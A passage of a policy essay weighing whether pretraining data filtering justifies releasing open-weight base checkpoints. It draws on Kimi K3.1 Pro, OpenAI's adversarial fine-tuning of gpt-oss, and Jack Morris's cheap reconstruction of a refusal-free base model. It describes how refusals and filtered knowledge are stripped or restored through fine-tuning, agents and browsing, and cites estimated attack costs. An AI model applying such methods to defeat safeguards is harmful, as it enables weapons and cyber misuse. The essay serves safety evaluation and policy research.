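The choice of fine-tuning data may also matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from the model's own predictions cause the most reversion. If so, the familiar questions in Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning data would have caused little reversion.

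The effect of timing is harder to reconcile with the theory. Tice and colleagues spread documents about well-behaved AIs throughout one model's pretraining, and gave another model a tenth as many at the end of pretraining. If only the amount of data mattered, the effect should have been much more durable in the first model, but the two were almost equal after post-training. The evidence on timing is mixed, though, since Glarou and Jaggi cite research in which safety measures introduced earlier generally held up better under later fine-tuning.

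Pretraining on good examples did not protect SafeLM from adversarial fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, or Tice and colleagues' model from fine-tuning on harmful advice. Elasticity can explain part of this, because the safety text was a small share of pretraining and the rest of the web contains every kind of behaviour. But if SafeLM had only drifted back to its base model, it would have remained safer than its counterpart. Instead, the attack eliminated the difference in safety between them.

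Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that does not depend on the size of the pretraining data. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest version of their model, applied to the first word of a response:

**rebound = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ²**

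Here *p* is the probability of a safe response, *a*ᵢ is the share of safe responses that begin with word *i*, and *b*ⱼ is the share of unsafe responses that begin with word *j*. A negative result means a pull towards unsafe behaviour. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time, always with the same first word, while its unsafe responses begin equally often with each of ten other words. The rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its safe responses also began equally often with each of ten words, the rebound would be −0.08.

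This suggests that varied refusals should last longer than a stock phrase. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of their training data. SafeLM's developers wrote refusals for many speakers and situations, which might help explain its resistance to harmless fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this.

Their account also predicts that safety training leaves a trace after its visible effect is gone. In their experiments, models that had lost their safe behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. This would help a developer repair a model after harmless fine-tuning, but it doesn't protect against someone who doesn't want to repair it.

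## What released open-weight models show

The best-documented filtering experiments on text used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Two companies have removed hazardous material from the training data of much larger open-weight models and reported the results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, compared its model with a version trained on unfiltered data, but apparently did not try to restore the missing skill. OpenAI fine-tuned its model aggressively, but had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

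### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter post about the launch, that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training. The company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

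Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run any code an attacker chooses, with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

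| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's task failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Most of the remaining improvement presumably came from the general coding and agent training that Moonshot kept. This supports the earlier doubt about filtering for cybersecurity.

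Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By the company's own figures, the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking ability from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. That limits what the release adds to attackers' options, but they can still use either model.

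### Which stage of training Moonshot changed

Moonshot probably did not filter the pretraining data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although news reports that it removed material from the "training corpus" could suggest that it did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with much more computing power spent on post-training. The Decoder (2026) had already reported the release of K3's weights and technical report. Maier's more specific account places the removed text in mid-training, which comes after the bulk of pretraining.

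It is unclear whether Moonshot repeated mid-training from an early K3 checkpoint or added a new round to the finished model. Either way, K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about computer security in pretraining. The 9.5-point drop therefore measures the effect of leaving out later practice, not of never training the model on the subject. The experiments on biothreat text give little guidance on how long such an effect would last.

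Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the skill. A collection of papers would probably not be enough training data for an attacker. Reinforcement learning on exploits requires vulnerable programs, a safe place to run them and an automatic check that each attack worked. Training a model this large is also expensive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the research organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, argues that this kind of misuse is mainly limited to well-resourced groups because fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise. It also notes that one group could share its modified version with everyone else.

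Refusals may not offer much of a second barrier. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated it. K3 was limited mainly by its ability, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The institutes tested this predecessor as released, without further training.

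### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models it released in August 2025 with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. To remove harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, the company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects that it had built for GPT-4o.

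Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual share of the pretraining data. Neither document reports how much text the filters removed or how accurate they were. Casper and colleagues complain that model documentation often omits how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took, which makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

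### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had specialist knowledge, good training data and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, so the attack was far more sophisticated than the fine-tuning in most academic studies.

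The first step, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its performance on a test of graduate-level science. This is consistent with earlier evidence that refusals are easy to remove, even after extensive safety training.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web. They also gave it public question sets, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, and material OpenAI had developed with experts. In early results, the model was weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had another OpenAI model insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

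The fine-tuned model improved on many of the biology tests. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On questions about what had gone wrong in published laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert's 42%. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on one of the team's four main tests and worse on the others.

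Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Browsing makes the filter harder to judge because the model can look up what it never learned, as in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book tests. Here, though, the model had to find useful pages itself, which is closer to how an attacker would use it.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model completed no attack without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. It mostly failed because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and stopped too early.

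That result is weak evidence about K3.1 Pro, a much larger model from a year later. Moonshot saw hacking ability rise as it scaled up post-training, whereas training on a few hundred challenges barely changed gpt-oss. The difference could come from the amount of training, the starting model or the tests.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Outside specialists reviewed the method at OpenAI's request and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One change added a test using laboratory procedures that are not available online.

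The decision to release also rested on a comparison with other open models. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability to what people could already download. They didn't fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level of capability.

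### Judging the filter without an unfiltered twin

None of this measures the pretraining filter's effect. OpenAI would have needed to train a second gpt-oss on the full data to measure that, and the larger model had taken 2.1 million chip-hours to train. Wallace and colleagues used o4-mini as a rough substitute. It performs about as well as gpt-oss on general science and mathematics, and OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data in the same way. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology.

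After the researchers had trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains in safety, and that an attacker might not gain much from extra pretraining on biology. Both conclusions follow from the same result, since restoring the data should hardly raise the score if halving it hardly lowered it. The attacker's limited gain is only partly reassuring, because it implies that the model already had most of the knowledge.

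The result doesn't clearly show that filtering was ineffective, though Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where it was. The two models differ in more than their biology data, and those other differences could easily hide a small effect. The comparison also mainly tests the effect of halving certain datasets. OpenAI had taken its filter for weapons-related text from GPT-4o and may have used the same one on o4-mini, in which case the comparison would not show that filter's effect at all. Halving a model's exposure to a subject is very different from nearly eliminating it, as *Deep Ignorance* aimed to do.

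Wallace and colleagues also did not try further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had removed, which would have been the most direct test of the filter. They acknowledge that this might raise the model's abilities beyond what reinforcement learning achieved. Unlike outside attackers, OpenAI had the removed text.

### Published and reconstructed base checkpoints

OpenAI released only post-trained versions of gpt-oss. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, published an approximation of the smaller model's missing base checkpoint. VentureBeat (2025) describes the method. Morris assumed that post-training had changed the model only slightly, so a small update could restore its original way of writing. He trained added weights in three layers, equal to 0.3% of the model's parameters, on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. He wanted the model to continue text again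 without learning anything new.

The training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3,000. The resulting model continues ordinary text and will produce instructions that the released version refuses to give, such as how to build a weapon. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. The model may still act like a polite assistant if the prompt is laid out as a conversation, so some of the post-training remains.

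Morris claims only to have approximated how the base model assigns probabilities to text, not to have recovered OpenAI's original weights. The experiment is still informative about dispositions, because it weakened refusals in a large commercial model using web text that no content filter would have reason to flag. It does not test the biology filter, because general web pages would restore little specialist knowledge and Morris did not measure that knowledge.

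Research groups have been more open with their base models. O'Brien and colleagues, the SafeLM team and the Evo 2 team all published their weights, which made possible several of the outside experiments described earlier.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose open models rarely test them with adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported doing so before release. They write that developers commonly block websites known for adult or toxic content, but have no standard practice for it.

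### What scale adds to the evidence

The large releases make it possible to run tests that are too hard for small research models. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers fewer than half of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly is too weak to test whether filtering would prevent a working attack on the Linux kernel. K3.1 Pro is capable enough for that test, and Moonshot's version of filtering mostly did not prevent such an attack. Tests of gpt-oss with web browsing are also closer to real misuse than a closed-book exam is.

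Moonshot also came closer to a controlled experiment than OpenAI did, because it compared the released model with a version trained on the security data. But the company removed text and reinforcement learning tasks together, so the result does not show which mattered more. The text might have taught the model facts about particular kinds of flaw, and the tasks might have given it practice in using them. An attacker might find one much easier to replace than the other.

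Moonshot could test whether the effect of the removal lasts by giving the versions trained with and without it the same further training on exploit tasks and measuring how quickly the gap between them closed. Outside researchers can fine-tune the published weights, but they don't have the version trained without the removal or the company's in-house test. As with Evo 2, they could not tell how much of any improvement was recovery of the lost skill.

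## Whether the evidence justifies releasing base checkpoints

Some developers have pointed to filtered pretraining data as a reason for releasing a model's weights, according to the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). For a base checkpoint the argument has to be a good one, because the model has no refusal training and the developer can't recall it. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

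1. The model lacks the dangerous capability.
2. Restoring the capability costs more than a likely attacker can pay.
3. Documents and tools that a user supplies do not make up the gap.
4. Release adds little to what people can already get.
5. The benefits to research and users are worth the remaining risk.

A developer needs either the first three or the fourth to be true, and needs the fifth in both cases because some risk always remains. If the first three are true, the model is of little use to an attacker, whatever else is available. If the fourth is true, attackers already have something just as good, so the first three hardly matter.

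### How much the model has to lack

Only filtering can support the first premise, because a base model trained on rewritten text or safety labels keeps its knowledge, and its safety depends on a disposition that fine-tuning can remove.

The filtering results are relative, though, and the premise is about an absolute level. A filtered model knows less than its unfiltered twin but may still know enough to be dangerous. Filtering left Chen and colleagues' model with two thirds of its advantage over guessing. For example, a much stronger model might score 80% without filtering on a test of weapons knowledge where experts start to worry at 60%. Lowering its score by 15 points would be an impressive result, but the model would still be above 60%.

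The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes release harder to justify. It calls for developers to assess the capability that a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model. Under that rule, a low score for dangerous capabilities at release is weak evidence of safety until someone has tried to raise it by fine-tuning.

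The best argument for the premise is still O'Brien and colleagues' point that precise facts come from a small share of documents. Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open models, applies this point to laboratory protocols, reagents and conditions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company still calls this an open research question, because a model that reasons well might reconstruct what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

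### What fifty dollars buys

The $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimate for one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack is the rent for about 10 hours of an H200 chip's time:

**10 H200-hours × $5 per hour = $50**

The experiment does not fully support the conclusion that someone could reverse the filtering for less than $100. The attack left the filtered models short of the fine-tuned baseline, and nobody has measured what it would cost to close the rest of the gap.

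Even so, compute looks like a poor barrier. An attack a hundred times as long would cost $5,000, which a small group could afford. An attack of the original length on a model a hundred times larger would cost roughly the same if every parameter is active for every token, although the attacker would also need machines with enough memory to hold the model.

Running the filter cost the defender about 230 times as much as one attack run costs an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues ran it for about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which comes to about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. That was still less than 1% of the training compute, so a developer has little reason to skip filtering.

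O'Brien and colleagues hope instead that the cost of data will deter attackers. The WMDP team reported spending $200,000 or more, at least 4,000 times the price of a fine-tuning run. That money also paid for exam questions an attacker wouldn't need, so the estimate of tens of thousands of dollars for attack data is a better comparison.

The cost therefore depends mostly on what the attacker starts with:

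| The attacker already has | Still needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable text and the skill to fine-tune | Computing time | $50 a run |
| The skill but not the text | Text and computing time | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| The text but not the skill | Computing time and help from a person or an AI agent | $50 a run, plus the help |
| A copy that somebody else has restored | Nothing | Nothing |

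The last row poses the biggest problem for the second premise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts attackers into four groups: ordinary users who run whatever models they find, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of a model developer. A released checkpoint is available to all four groups at once, and a more capable group can publish a modified copy for ordinary users to run.

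Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards, many of them easy to find by searching for "uncensored". Removing refusals is much easier than teaching a model virology, so this count is weak evidence of how many people would restore filtered knowledge. But only one person needs to restore that knowledge and share the model for others to use it, and that person may have very different resources from a typical attacker.

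If compute is the bottleneck, the second premise is false for models of the size tested. If data is the bottleneck, the premise is already false for viral sequences, and for other data it may be true until somebody publishes a good collection. If expertise is the bottleneck, the filter holds back ordinary users as long as fine-tuning takes skill and nobody shares a copy of the model with the filtered knowledge restored. Casper and colleagues write that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether finding the data is a meaningful obstacle.

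Whether an added expense deters an attacker also depends on their other expenses. Someone seriously trying to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and time, so another $50 would not stop them, and even $50,000 might not. The same sum could easily stop someone who is only curious or who would give up at the first difficulty.

### AI agents as the missing expert

An attacker without the skill to fine-tune could ask an AI agent to do it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on a harmless version of this job. Each agent has 10 hours on one H100 chip to raise a small base model's score on a given test. This computing budget is close to that of one *Deep Ignorance* attack run. According to Epoch AI's description, the base models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the agents get no starter code, suggested strategy or human help. They find their own data on the web and choose their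 own training method.

The best agent in the March 2026 version brought the models to an average of 23.2% across the tests, and the best in a machine-learning conference version later that year reached 27.9%. The official instruction-tuned versions of the same models, made by professional teams, averaged 51.1%. The benchmark paper concludes that agents can handle focused post-training but not the broad kind needed for a good general assistant. An attacker who wants to restore a model's knowledge of one subject needs only the focused kind. The agents tested included Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

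This is fairly direct evidence that the expertise barrier is getting lower, but weaker evidence about the data barrier. Good text for teaching mathematics or coding is plentiful, and an agent can check its progress against right answers. Hazardous laboratory knowledge is harder to find, and an agent can't tell whether a protocol works unless somebody tries it. Companies may also block such requests to their own agents, but that wouldn't stop someone from using an open-weight agent with its refusals removed.

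Agents are therefore likely to weaken the protection that scarce expertise provides before they weaken the protection that scarce data provides. GovAI's argument for filtering, that fine-tuning takes time and skill, will become weaker as agents improve.

### Supplied documents and O'Brien's reassessment

The third premise has the least support, given the open-book results in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues played down those results, arguing that a person with a search tool would not need the model.

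In autumn 2026, O'Brien publicly took back much of that argument. He wrote that he had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025, when they gave little help to someone who already had the right documents or tools. He changed his mind because, although he knows how to code, a group of Claude agents running his experiments around the clock still helps him enormously. An attacker with the right papers might get the same kind of help.

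O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune on the missing subject or put the information in the prompt. He worries that his paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. The paper did report the weaknesses, but he thinks it should have presented the result mainly as a warning that stopping a model from learning a subject is insufficient once anyone can change the weights. He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the subject when the prompt supplies the facts. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and he wants developers of open models to invest in tamper resistance immediately.

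His readers disagreed about whether anyone was making the mistake he described. One, who had seen little about filtering from developers of open models, asked which companies treated it as robust. The worry seems to have some basis, since the AI Security Institute has said, without naming any companies, that developers have cited filtering to justify releases.

Another reader thought that companies advertising filtered models generally release weak ones under a famous name, so the filter hardly matters. O'Brien replied by citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong model. Moonshot AI had advertised a reduction in its hacking ability, which O'Brien considered small. The reader expected the version with public weights to be less capable than the one Moonshot was demonstrating. A third reader had gone from pessimism about filtering to more optimism, the opposite of O'Brien's shift, but gave no reason in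 the reply.

O'Brien's reassessment contains no new measurements, and his experience with coding agents may not carry over to laboratory biology, where an agent can't run the experiments by itself. But he is right that the old reply depended on models offering little more than a search engine. That assumption was reasonable for a 7-billion-parameter model answering one question at a time, but it is a bad basis for releasing a model that can plan a search, read fifty papers and explain where a procedure went wrong.

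The premise could still hold, because the open-book test gave each model exactly the right abstract and so didn't test whether it could find one. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for information in their field better than novices do, so a model that knows no virology might also search badly, misjudge sources and miss errors. As far as they know, nobody has compared large models with and without the background knowledge on realistic research tasks. If the model without it did much worse even with good tools, filtering would be worth considerably more than the open-book test suggests.

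### Comparing a release with what is already available

Advocates of open models often argue from marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which an open model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. In symbols:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

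"Marginal" does not mean small here. A clarification in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two members of the team, says that they do not assume the risk is low and want people to assess it in advance.

The method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. For a filtered base checkpoint, they might look like this:

1. Specify the threat, such as a novice who wants help growing a particular pathogen.
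2. Estimate the risk that this person already poses without any open model.
3. Examine existing defences, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Gather evidence of how much the checkpoint would add, including after fine-tuning.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most of the research did not clearly establish the marginal risk. They argue that much of the disagreement about open models came from people covering different steps of the method and making different assumptions. The lack of clear evidence does not show that releasing a model adds no risk.

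By this standard, releasing the *Deep Ignorance* models was easy to defend. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was already available and scored far higher on the biothreat questions than even the unfiltered baseline. An attacker would have had no reason to choose any of the *Deep Ignorance* models, so the release would have been safe even without the filter.

Thinking Machines used the same reasoning for its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models already give. The attack was milder than the one Wallace and colleagues carried out on gpt-oss with web browsing and specialist training data, because the company describes training for compliance and not for additional skill. The milder test still seems sufficient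 for a model that the company places behind the frontier.

Filtering played no part in that decision, which points to a problem with using filtering to justify a release. If people can already download an equally capable unfiltered model, the new release adds little risk, but its filter protects nobody because an attacker can use the other model. The filter matters when the new model is the most capable one people can download. In that case the fourth premise is false, and the argument depends on the first three, for which the best-controlled evidence comes from models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

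One developer's filter is also more useful if other developers filter too. Moonshot's decision illustrates the difficulty, since a rival open model scored higher on Moonshot's hacking test than the version Moonshot released.

Comparing each new release with existing models can mislead when releases are frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5% over the one before, the total would be 63% higher than at the start, even though every developer could truthfully call its own increase small. The report also estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks. A developer who compares a release with closed models may therefore treat a capability as already available when the public can use it only through a monitored service.

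### Putting numbers on costs and benefits

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made one of the few attempts to weigh deaths against benefits in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Greenblatt considers models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, and compares releasing their weights with keeping them behind good safeguards. Greenblatt estimates that release would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, though this estimate is very uncertain.

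Greenblatt takes Covid's death toll as 30 million and puts the increase in the yearly chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths, so the larger total needs an increase of about 0.33% or a few much worse pandemics:

**30 million deaths × 0.33% a year ≈ 100,000 deaths a year**

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that open weights provide that much more ordinary economic benefit than the same model behind an API.

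The essay suggests that filtering virology data, or a robust form of unlearning, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three by making misuse more annoying and perhaps less effective. Applied to the average above, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year and leave 33,000 to 50,000 deaths. The factor is a guess, but it illustrates how a filter can be extremely worthwhile and still leave too many deaths to justify a release.

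Greenblatt concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because Greenblatt estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI systems take over and believes open weights reduce that chance by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. The benefit would shrink if companies gave researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, calls them a "large tax in blood", and expects them to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and spread by themselves.

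One respondent disputed the research benefit, having found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. They seemed mostly to use versions with 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, a developer could get most of the benefit by releasing a small model and keeping the largest one private. The respondent added that filtering out biology data has less of a downside for small models, whose customers mostly want mathematics and code. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models as the tools improved.

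Base checkpoints allow some research that an assistant model can't. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated how people really talk, including abusively, and so needed a model without safety filters. The matched checkpoints from *Deep Ignorance* let other researchers study what removing a subject does inside a network. EleutherAI, which has long published open models, argues that safeguards should suit the needs of people who work with open weights, and that methods borrowed from closed services fail as soon as someone fine-tunes the model. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that some research needs more than the weights. Tracing a model's bias to its sources, for instance, requires the training data, which few developers publish.

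A fair assessment would count only the benefits that require public weights, because a company can offer fine-tuning on its own servers or give vetted researchers full access to a checkpoint without publishing it. Z.AI, which helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. These arrangements lose some benefits of open weights, such as private use on one's own machines and freedom from the developer's approval.

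Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both open and closed models. They write that some models might enable serious misuse even if released with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. They also note that companies have little incentive to pay for better safeguards in open models. That incentive is even weaker when a developer can satisfy critics with a cheap filter.

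### Withholding the base checkpoint

A developer could publish only the post-trained assistant, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The assistant's refusals would stop many people who simply type in a harmful request, including some who act on impulse. A base model lacks these refusals, though it is more awkward to use.

Withholding the base model does little to stop a determined attacker. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove many of Llama 2's refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which the assistant itself produced such examples when prompted, so an attacker doesn't have to write them. Jack Morris approximated the unreleased gpt-oss base model with about $3,000 of computing time. The assistant also generally retains any dangerous knowledge the base model learned.

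The assistant may be more dangerous than the base model. Official post-training gives a model skills that are expensive to reproduce, which is why the professionally trained versions in *PostTrainBench* scored nearly twice as high as those trained by the best AI agent. Moonshot traced Kimi's growing hacking ability to mid-training and reinforcement learning. Publishing only an early base checkpoint would keep more of these skills from an attacker than publishing only the assistant. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes this arrangement of an open base model with a closed product built on it.

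| What the developer publishes | Casual misuse | Determined attacker | Research on pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | Refusals stop some of it | Removes refusals and keeps the trained skills | Limited |
| Base model only | No refusals, but harder to use | Has to supply the post-training | Possible |
| Both | Refusals stop only those who use the assistant | Chooses the more useful one | Possible, with a direct comparison |

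If a developer has already decided to release the assistant, also releasing the base checkpoint therefore adds a small risk, mainly from users who would not have bothered to remove refusals, and has a real benefit for research. Most of the risk comes from releasing any weights that contain dangerous knowledge.

### Developers with no harmful purpose

The argument is different for most people who fine-tune a model, because they are not trying to attack anything. A school building a homework helper needs to know whether its product will behave badly by accident, not how hard it would be to restore dangerous knowledge.

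Filtering does well here. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing biology, so a school would probably not restore a dangerous subject by training on lessons. The exception is a developer who legitimately needs the subject, such as a vaccine laboratory that trains a filtered model on virology papers. An attacker would do the same training, and if the laboratory publishes the weights, everyone gets the restored model. Greenblatt asks such developers not to publish the resulting model and to secure it well.

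Dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests, are less dependable. A school that fine-tunes a base checkpoint has to add its own refusal training. If it starts from an assistant model instead, fine-tuning can accidentally weaken the model's refusals, even if safety-oriented pretraining limits the damage.

A developer who publishes a base checkpoint could easily help by including its refusal examples. An attacker would ignore them, but that is no reason to withhold them from everyone else. Corrections are harder to deliver, because the makers of products built on open weights have to find out about a fix and choose to install it, whereas a fix to a hosted model reaches every customer.

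### The tests a developer would need to publish

On present evidence, a developer can justify releasing a small filtered base model by showing that stronger models are already available. Filtering alone does not justify releasing a model that would be the most capable open one in a dangerous subject. The first premise is plausible but has not been tested at that size, the second depends on a data shortage that nobody has measured, and the third is probably false.

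Few developers publish the tests that could change this. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. Six sets of documentation mentioned curating data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and one, for gpt-oss, reported tests in which the developer tampered with the model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices it proposes for open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* ranks filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove, and it also prioritizes testing against deliberate retraining for misuse.

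For a base checkpoint, the tests would have to match the premises:

| Premise | Test to publish | Result that would support release |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Compare it with an unfiltered twin, or with twins at several smaller sizes, on written and practical tasks. Report how much text the filter removed and how often it was wrong. | The model is below a danger level set in advance, as well as below its twin |
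| Restoring it costs too much | Have an outside team fine-tune it with the best learning rate they can find, on public text and on the removed documents, until it matches the twin. Repeat the attack with an AI agent doing the work. | Recovery is expensive in compute, data and working hours combined, even with the agent's help |
| Supplied information doesn't close the gap | Give the model and its twin web search and long research tasks, before and after fine-tuning | The filtered model stays far behind and below the danger level |
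| Release adds little | Apply the same fine-tuning and tools to the best models already available for download, and compare with a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest release | The model adds little on either comparison |
| The benefits are worth the risk | List the uses that need public base weights and that hosted fine-tuning or vetted access can't serve, and have independent reviewers weigh them against the remaining risk | The reviewers still favour release when they assume that somebody will restore the capability and share it |
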